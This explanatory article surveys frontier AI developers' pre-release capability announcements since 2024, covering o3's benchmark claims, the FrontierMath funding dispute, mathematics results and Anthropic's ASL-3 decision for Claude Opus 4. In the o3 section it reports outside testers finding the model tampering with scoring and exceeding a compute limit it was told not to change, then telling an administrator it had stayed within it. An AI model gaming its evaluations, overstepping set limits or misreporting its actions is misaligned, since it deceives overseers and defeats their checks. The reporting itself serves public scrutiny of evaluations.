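# Voluntary pre-release announcements of frontier AI capabilities since 2024

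## What is a voluntary pre-release announcement, and who proposed making it compulsory?

A pre-release announcement is a developer's public statement about what its artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, made before or when the public can first use the model. It is voluntary if no law plainly required it. The important ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published test results for its o3 model in December 2024, months before releasing the model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without putting it on general release.

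"Pre-release" can cover a long time, because a company may use a model internally well before anyone outside has heard of it. "Voluntary" is also inexact, because companies made some of these announcements freely and others to keep a promise or after a leak.

### From training to release

Developers train models rather than program them, and they find out what a model can do largely by trying it. Testing starts during training and continues afterwards. Staff run the model through standard sets of problems, and specialists try to get it to help with dangerous tasks, such as work on a pathogen or a computer break-in. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way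 to draw them out.

Internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model, overlaps with testing. Employees use the model for programming, research and producing training data for its successors. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this stage lasts weeks or months, and that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

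The next stage, which is optional, is limited access, when only government testers, independent evaluators or trusted customers can use the model. General release opens it to anyone who signs up or pays. Both can happen at the same time. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, the abilities that most worried the company. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, does not have those safeguards.

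Outsiders may know nothing about a system until the last of these stages. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment from the safety organization Apollo Research, opens by predicting that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep quiet about this. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that a disclosure can tip off competitors to a new training run, reveal how a company divides its computing power, or push rivals to speed up their own work. They think summaries, short delays and confidential reports to regulators would address most of these concerns.

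Safety testing also developed around the release date. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, compares the practice with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Those tests suit products whose main danger is to the buyer, but a thief can steal an AI model, or an employee can misuse it, before its release.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

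A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Within each area, the company sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Specialists call the difference uplift. Once a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI's policy is to withhold it from outside users until safeguards against misuse are in place, and to guard it more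 tightly against theft.

When a company calls a model "High", it has judged the model against its own definition and has not relied on a single test score. Automated tests give a first indication, and staff compile the results in a report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges that the model is over the threshold, is not over it, or needs deeper study. The company's leadership can reject the committee's recommendations.

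The fullest public account usually comes in a system card, the developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. The developer both writes and edits this report. For example, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated April 7. A day later, it corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, and removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

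When tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, its developer can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as if it had. In a mild case from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to set out the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

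### The proposal of October 2024

On October 15, 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in Time. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and policy, and left in April 2024 after losing hope that the company would handle more powerful systems responsibly. He later co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and Ball had criticized it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024.

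Under the first of Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures, a frontier lab should inform the public when it first observes that it has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the lab's own safety plan. The lab would disclose that it had the capability but not how it achieved it. The federal government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement for the lab, in which case the lab could stay anonymous. The other three measures were publishing the goals and principles that a company trains its models to follow, publishing its reasons for thinking the models safe, and protecting whistleblowers. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that all four could be either required by law or adopted voluntarily.

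Their argument starts from unequal information. A few companies do the most advanced research and, unlike in the past, rarely publish it. The same companies say that society should settle AI policy by democratic deliberation. Ball and Kokotajlo answered that people cannot deliberate about systems they don't know exist, and that the public may pass clumsy laws that do harm or fail to act when a response is warranted. They also thought it conceivable that companies could build systems of world-changing capability that only their own staff, and perhaps senior US officials, knew about. They wrote that this would be a power imbalance incompatible with republican government.

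The last point matters because a confidential briefing would be enough if the only problem were badly informed legislators. But if the problem is that a company and a few officials share knowledge that everyone else lacks, a confidential briefing is part of it, and only a public statement would solve it.

Ball gave an example in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the article. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), then placed its models at AI Safety Level 2. Under Ball's proposal, if the company became convinced that a model had reached Level 3 for the first time, some mechanism would inform the public, without dwelling on how the model had got there. For this to work, every lab would have to publish a safety plan, which most but not all had done. The scheme included no government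 audits, so Ball relied on whistleblowers to enforce it. An employee who saw their lab depart from its published plan could take the evidence to the government.

Kokotajlo had faced some of these obstacles himself. OpenAI's exit papers included a clause against disparaging the company, backed by a threat to take away his vested shares. He refused to sign. After a public outcry, OpenAI changed its policy, and he kept the shares.

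Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the same measure for different reasons. Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules for the years ahead. He preferred that companies largely govern themselves, with transparency to keep their incentives healthy. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that moves decisions about frontier AI from companies to government and the public, and saw disclosure as the groundwork for it. Evidence that companies disclose well without a law would please Ball but would not weaken much of Kokotajlo's case. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, liked the proposals but doubted that companies would follow them consistently in good faith, so he also wanted mandatory third-party testing.

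The measure depends entirely on the lab's own safety plan, and companies rewrite their plans. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so after that date a highly persuasive model would not have triggered a disclosure on that ground. Anthropic put five versions of its RSP into effect between February and July 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer bases its recommendations on AI Safety Levels, the scale Ball had used for his example. Neither company's plan has a threshold for mathematics.

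The word "observes" is also a problem, because Ball had in mind a lab that was convinced its model had the capability. A lab that makes a precautionary designation has only failed to rule out that its model has the capability, so on a strict reading it would not have to tell the public anything. The promised anonymity was also weaker than it sounds, because Ball and Kokotajlo named only four companies at the leading edge.

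Ball has since gone to work for OpenAI, one of those four. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had agreed to lead a new team there called Strategic Futures. In *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball said he would start on July 6 and work on both proposals for legislation and OpenAI's internal governance. He added that the company would have no say over what he writes in the newsletter. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) still ranked the concentration of power as the largest and most serious long-run risk.

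### Degrees of voluntariness

A company makes a spontaneous statement when it publishes a test score that it had not promised to release and could have delayed or withheld.

Developers make other statements to keep a promise in their own frameworks. OpenAI promises to release its test results and its reasons for going ahead "for major deployments", with redactions where it thinks necessary. The clause does not define a major deployment, and it does not clearly cover a model that only employees use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 included a similar promise to release key materials on the evaluation and deployment of its models.

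By July 2026 Anthropic had gone further, promising to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks significantly beyond those it had already analyzed in public. This is close to what Ball and Kokotajlo asked for, but differs in two ways. The 30 days run from the company's determination, which may come some time after the first observation. The promise also covers only the risks of automated research and of misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), so a new ability to work with pathogens would not by itself require a published analysis.

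A company can revise a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

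In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would, among other things, publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* counts both sets of commitments as voluntary self-governance. Neither carries a legal penalty, though breaking a promise to a government is harder for a company to justify than amending its own policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has made some such promises legally binding.

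The least voluntary announcement is one that follows a leak. A company that confirms a model's existence after the press has found out may still have no legal duty to speak. But it can no longer decide whether the public will know about the model, and can choose only what to add and how to word it.

### Five questions for each case

The announcements since 2024 differ so much that a bare count of them would mean little. Five questions make them comparable.

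- What did the developer reveal? It may be a result, such as a test score or a solved problem, which others can in principle repeat. It may be a classification, such as "High", which rests on the developer's judgment. Or it may be a forecast about models still to come, which nobody can check until they arrive.
- When did the developer speak, counting both from its first observation of the capability and from release? The first interval is the time for which the company alone knew, and the second is the time that everybody else had to prepare. Outsiders can seldom date the first observation. The six weeks for Mythos Preview, for example, run from its availability to staff, and someone may have noticed its abilities earlier or later than that.
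- To whom did it speak? A government or a group of partners may hear before the public does, or hear more.
- Who could check it? Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Someone who has only the system card can compare its statements with one another, but cannot run the tests again.
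- What prompted it? The cause may be a promise, a leak, a rival's launch, a wish to warn people or a wish to impress customers, and more than one of these can be at work. Companies do not always give their reasons, and the timing is then often the best evidence there is.

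## What did early benchmark and mathematics results tell the public?

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented test results for o3, a "reasoning" model that its customers could not yet use. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, who led research, showed the results in a half-hour livestream, the last in a series of daily announcements called the 12 Days of OpenAI. The company released o3 almost four months later, on April 16, 2025.

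The day before OpenAI's announcement, The Information reported that the company was preparing a model called o3 (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). But the scores were new, and OpenAI could have kept them until the release. On familiar tests, o3 scored 71.7% on a set of real programming tasks and 96.7% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Two other results drew most of the attention, one on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI and the other on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

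### The ARC-AGI score and its price

The researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one example from the livestream, the rule was to count the colored squares inside each yellow block and draw a border of that width around it. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorized answers should be of little use. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, solved 5% of them.

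The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI test, ran o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles that it calls its "semi-private" set. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the developer's servers, so the organizers keep another, fully private set away from such models. Because the foundation ran the test, the ARC-AGI result had better outside support than most of the day's figures, which came from OpenAI's own evaluations, according to the news report *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024).

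OpenAI chose two levels of computing power for the test. At the lower level, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%. At the higher level, it made 1,024 attempts, used about 172 times the computing power and scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with prices updated since, puts the cost per puzzle at about $26 for the lower level and $4,560 for the higher. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

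The cheaper run cost $2,680, about five times as much as paying a person, and the more expensive run cost $456,000, about 900 times as much. The expensive run solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100, at an extra cost of roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

According to the published counts, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. The counts suggest that the extra money spent on the higher-scoring run paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, had told the livestream audience that the higher score came from asking o3 to think longer. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a technical analysis from the same day, interpreted the system as submitting whichever answer came up most often.

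Nobody could have done this arithmetic with confidence in December. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) quoted the foundation's note that the cost of the high-compute run was unavailable because OpenAI had not set a price. The foundation later changed its estimates twice, each time using the price of a different OpenAI model. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported the first revision, which raised the high-compute estimate from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a puzzle. Multiplying the published token counts by each price gives the following figures.

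| Priced in | Model whose price was used | Six attempts, per puzzle | 1,024 attempts, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $20 | not published, about $3,400 at the same rate |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | about $26 | $4,560 |

The number of tokens was the same throughout. The dollar figures are estimates of what a customer would have paid if the model had been for sale, and OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different.

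A score achieved at a high price is still meaningful. If a model solves a puzzle by making a thousand attempts and taking a vote, it has the ability, and a government or a large company could pay to use it. Prices for a given level of performance also tend to fall. Chollet advised readers to plan for these abilities to compete with human work on cost "within a fairly short timeline". The 87.5% score was therefore useful evidence of where the technology was going, but a poor guide to the next product. Readers needed both the score and the price to see this, and the price information available in December was incomplete.

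Two other details make the jump look smaller. OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for that use, but the foundation had not tested a version without this training and could not say how much it had helped. The comparison with GPT-4o's 5% also leaves out o1, the model just before o3, which a chart in the livestream showed at up to 32%. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough, but he added that o3 failed some very easy puzzles and that he did not think it was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly everything.

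### The released model was a different one

ARC Prize tested o3 again after its release, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores. The December model had scored 75.7% and 87.5% on the semi-private puzzles, while the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to answer easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version introduced in March 2025, o3 scored below 3% at the low and medium settings.

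OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the model tested in December. The released model could read images, and OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products. It had not been trained directly on the puzzles, though its training data probably included some of them from the web. It also had less computing power available than the December version. According to *Nobody's perfect*, a trade-press account of the retests, ARC Prize found that every version of o3 on sale was smaller than the one it had tested in December.

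o3's score on FrontierMath was also lower in testing after its release than in OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced the benchmark in November 2024. Its problems typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. Chen said on the livestream that every available model scored below 2%, and that o3 "in aggressive test-time settings" got over 25%. OpenAI's chart gave 25.2%. Two days after the release, Epoch AI reported that o3 scored about 10% in its own test. Crouse (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3* that two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini, did better.

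Epoch AI suggested that o3 might have scored lower than OpenAI first reported because OpenAI had used better supporting software, more computing power, or a different set of problems. The November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while the version Epoch AI used had 290. Wenda Zhou, who works at OpenAI, said that the company had optimized the released model for cost and usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

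Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the December chart also showed a lower-bound score in line with Epoch AI's later result, and concludes that OpenAI had not exactly lied. Few viewers would have known how to read the chart. Interconnects explains that in OpenAI's charts for o1, the solid part of a bar showed accuracy on a single attempt and the shaded part showed the result of a vote among 64 attempts, a detail people commonly missed.

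None of this makes the 25% figure false, but it came from a model and a setting that customers never got, and for four months it was the only figure anyone quoted.

### OpenAI had paid for the mathematics test

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a math benchmark that had appeared independent. Its problems were new and unpublished, and more than 60 mathematicians had helped write them. On the day of the o3 livestream, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the footnote first revealed the connection, and that many of the mathematicians still did not know about it.

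Further details emerged in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalizing those 50 problems as a held-out set. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without its permission. Epoch AI had asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November but received it only shortly before the o3 event. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

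Access to the answers matters because a developer could train on them, or could make many small choices that happen to suit the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. Meyer (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had nonetheless used its access while training o3, but the company had not replied by the time *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* was published. The headline quotes the researcher Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who thought the presentation was designed to make OpenAI look closer to general intelligence than it was.

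The available evidence does not support an accusation of cheating. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's later *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about OpenAI's practice, but they cannot settle what happened with o3.

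The complaint about disclosure, however, is justified. On December 20, the public heard that o3 had set a record on someone else's test, but OpenAI had run the test itself on problems it owned. No outsider could check the score that day, and very few knew of a reason to.

### Where these tests stand now

Both tests are now obsolete as measures of the best models. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The model also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a small group of exceptionally hard problems added after the o3 event, which works out to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

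The old scores have also become harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of these problems were presumably used to calculate o3's scores of 25% and 10%, so neither score is as exact as it looked.

Newer tests have the same problems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertised 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the ARC Prize Foundation confirmed this figure, but only with a particularly powerful harness (the tools and settings that surround a model during a test). With the benchmark's standard harness, the same model scored 63%. A footnote in OpenAI's post disclosed the harness, but not the lower score.

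Forlini also compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several numbers had changed within hours. OpenAI's figure for how often Astra makes things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The company said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the performance users would get, and that most results vary by a few points with the exact setup. Readers have to rely on OpenAI for figures like this, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not even state how many questions that test contained.

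### What December left out

In the o3 livestream, OpenAI gave no results for dangerous capabilities, such as how much o3 could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or how it behaved when left to work alone. The presenters said that safety testing was under way. According to Coconote's transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply for early access, first to o3-mini and later to o3. It planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and o3 "shortly after that". The presenters also described a new method for training models to reason about safety rules before they answer.

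OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited applicants to build new tests and controlled demonstrations of serious harm. The page said the program did not replace the company's formal testing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* reported that testers would have to wait several weeks for o3, the main model.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on the day of the announcement that safety testing was only starting, so it would be unfair to assume that the company was hiding finished results. But OpenAI had measured o3 on mathematics, science and programming, and promoted the scores, before it knew much about how the model could be misused. In an interview that same week, Altman had said he would prefer a federal testing framework to be in place before OpenAI released new reasoning models. No such framework existed when OpenAI released o3 in April.

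The system card that OpenAI published with the release supplied most of the missing information. The company had updated its safety framework that month, so it judged o3 by definitions that had not been in force when it announced the model. Its Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity or for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI also wrote in the card that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It had first given that warning in the system card for deep research, a tool built on an early version of o3 and launched in February 2025.

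Several outside groups had tested o3 before its release, and the card summarizes what they found:

- METR, which had 15 days, estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. In about 1% of attempts, o3 tried to cheat. On one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.
- Apollo Research set o3 a job with a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised it to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount.
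- Pattern Labs, a security company, gave o3 a series of hacking challenges. It solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

The US and British governments' AI institutes also had early access, though the card does not give their results. OpenAI found that o3 gave false answers 33% of the time in a test of facts about people, about twice as often as o1. In December, OpenAI had shown only tests on which o3 was better than its predecessor, a small case of selective announcement.

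The December event gave the public four months' notice that AI reasoning was improving faster than most people had expected. Anyone deciding whether to worry about o3 in particular had to wait until the day of its public release.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

In mathematics, a developer can show a model's work as well as its score. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Both models solved five, scoring 35 out of 42.

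The announcements differed in who had graded the work. OpenAI announced its result first, on July 19, the day of the closing ceremony. It had asked three former medalists to grade its model's proofs, which it posted online. Google DeepMind waited until July 21 and had an official grade from the competition's coordinators.

A dispute followed over when the companies should have announced their results. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the organizers had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Other people close to the competition said the organizers had asked companies to wait until a week after the ceremony. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a member of the competition's board had asked the company to wait only until the ceremony was over, and that it had. OpenAI had not entered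 the official grading process, so it may not have received the same instructions as Google DeepMind. Either way, both companies had a reason to hurry because a rival was about to announce, and the organizers could not enforce a date.

OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Google began selling a faster version of its model on August 1, and that version performed at bronze-medal level in the company's own tests. As with o3, the announced model was more capable than the product that followed.

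By 2026, unreleased models had moved from competition questions to open research problems. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Without the number of problems attempted, readers could not judge how often the model succeeded.

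OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published on September 8, is even more famous but may not belong in this group. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers five days before publication, and it is unclear whether the agents ran on Astra or on an unreleased model.

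### What a computer-checked proof settles

The public has to take an unreleased model's test score on trust, or rely on the few people with access. Anyone with enough expertise can check a proof for mistakes, but doing so for a long research proof can take specialists months, and no one has that much time for each of 722 manuscripts.

Computer-checked proofs remove most of that work. A human or AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A program then checks each step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how, and a skeptic can run the check on their own computer without using the model. This is the strongest form of outside verification in any of these cases, and it can be done on the day of publication.

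People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the problem mathematicians meant, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement doesn't solve that problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing collection, and AI wrote the other 18, which Epoch AI warned might contain errors. It added that Lean surely has bugs, but expected false approvals to be extremely rare.

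Translating a proof into Lean can also take an enormous amount of work. When an OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's conjectures about distances between points, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep earlier result from scratch. The Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported that only about 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, so the rest need human readers. The work of translation may be part of the reason.

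Even a fully checked proof does not show how many attempts failed, what the computing cost or how much people helped. Epoch AI complained that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about their methods. In its own test, the results depended on the number of attempts and the budget. With one attempt and $300 for each of the 68 problems, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. After further attempts with larger budgets, for more than $220,000 in all, the total reached five. Epoch AI published these figures on September 1, two days before OpenAI launched the model, so the public had an outsider's account of its limits before the company's own announcement.

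A proof also does not show what else the model can do. Skill at long, exact reasoning may well carry over to finding flaws in software, but a theorem about prime numbers cannot show whether it has, what the model can do with pathogens, or whether it follows instructions. Answering those questions requires tests like those in o3's system card. Without them, a model can be known worldwide for its mathematics even though outsiders have seen none of its safety results.

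## Why did Anthropic launch Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards?

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and announced that it had put the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had never used before. The company was mainly worried about biological weapons. After testing the model, Anthropic could no longer rule out that it could help an amateur build one. That was enough under the company's own rules to apply the stricter safeguards, although Anthropic did not claim that the model had this ability.

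### A rule about the burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy then in force, sets a capability threshold called CBRN-3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

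To keep a model under the ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it was far enough below the Capability Threshold. The company had to map the likely routes to misuse and run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to try seriously to draw out those skills, using a version without safety training. Anthropic also had to forecast informally whether more training or better technique would soon change the results. If it could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a model could stay in this position for a long time without being demonstrably close to the threshold.

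Anthropic had introduced this approach on October 15, 2024, the day Ball and Kokotajlo published their proposal. The earlier policy relied on tests fixed in advance, which the company thought could miss new risks or warn of danger too early. The same revision also changed the meaning of safety levels, which had described both models and safeguards, so that they described only safeguards. Under that definition, Opus 4 was never an "ASL-3 model", though many people called it one.

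It is not entirely clear whether Anthropic chose ASL-3 or was obliged to use it. In its launch-day announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "proactively decided" on the higher standard and that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But it also wrote that it must apply the higher standard if it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, to put the new safeguards on its next model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice with them. Tests of Opus 4 then gave unclear results, so the rule required the safeguards Anthropic had already decided to use.

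Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 in February 2025. It judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold, but had seen some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work and warned that near-future models might need more protection. The warning came true in a limited sense three months later, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

### What the biological tests found

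Anthropic designs most of its tests to rule a danger out. If a model does badly on them, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. It designs a few to rule a danger in, and these are harder to run because they usually involve human volunteers or contractors.

The most direct evidence on Opus 4 came from a controlled trial of how much access to a Claude model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The participants were contractors from two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

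In the system card, Anthropic reports that the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched on the same day, and 1.53 times for Sonnet 3.7 when Deloitte regraded the earlier trial by the new standard.

Anthropic's analysis had put the acceptable limit for uplift at 2.8 times, and the level that would create significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to it to clear the model. The groups were small, which supports that decision. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times if the true values were at opposite edges of those margins.

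There was also evidence that stricter safeguards might not be needed. Every participant made at least one critical error. Even a sound written plan would not be enough, because carrying it out also takes materials, persistence and practical skill learned in a laboratory. Anthropic conceded that it did not know how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world, and that the experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier practical skill is.

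The other biological tests for ASL-3 did not settle the matter.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% | Better on 17 of 33 |
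| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |
| Four sets of laboratory-skills questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 passed Anthropic's threshold for ruling the danger in. The company wrote that its concern had increased but did not treat one score as decisive. The questions with images were no longer informative because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic thought the human grading made that test unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in certain parts of the process. They also saw the model make critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

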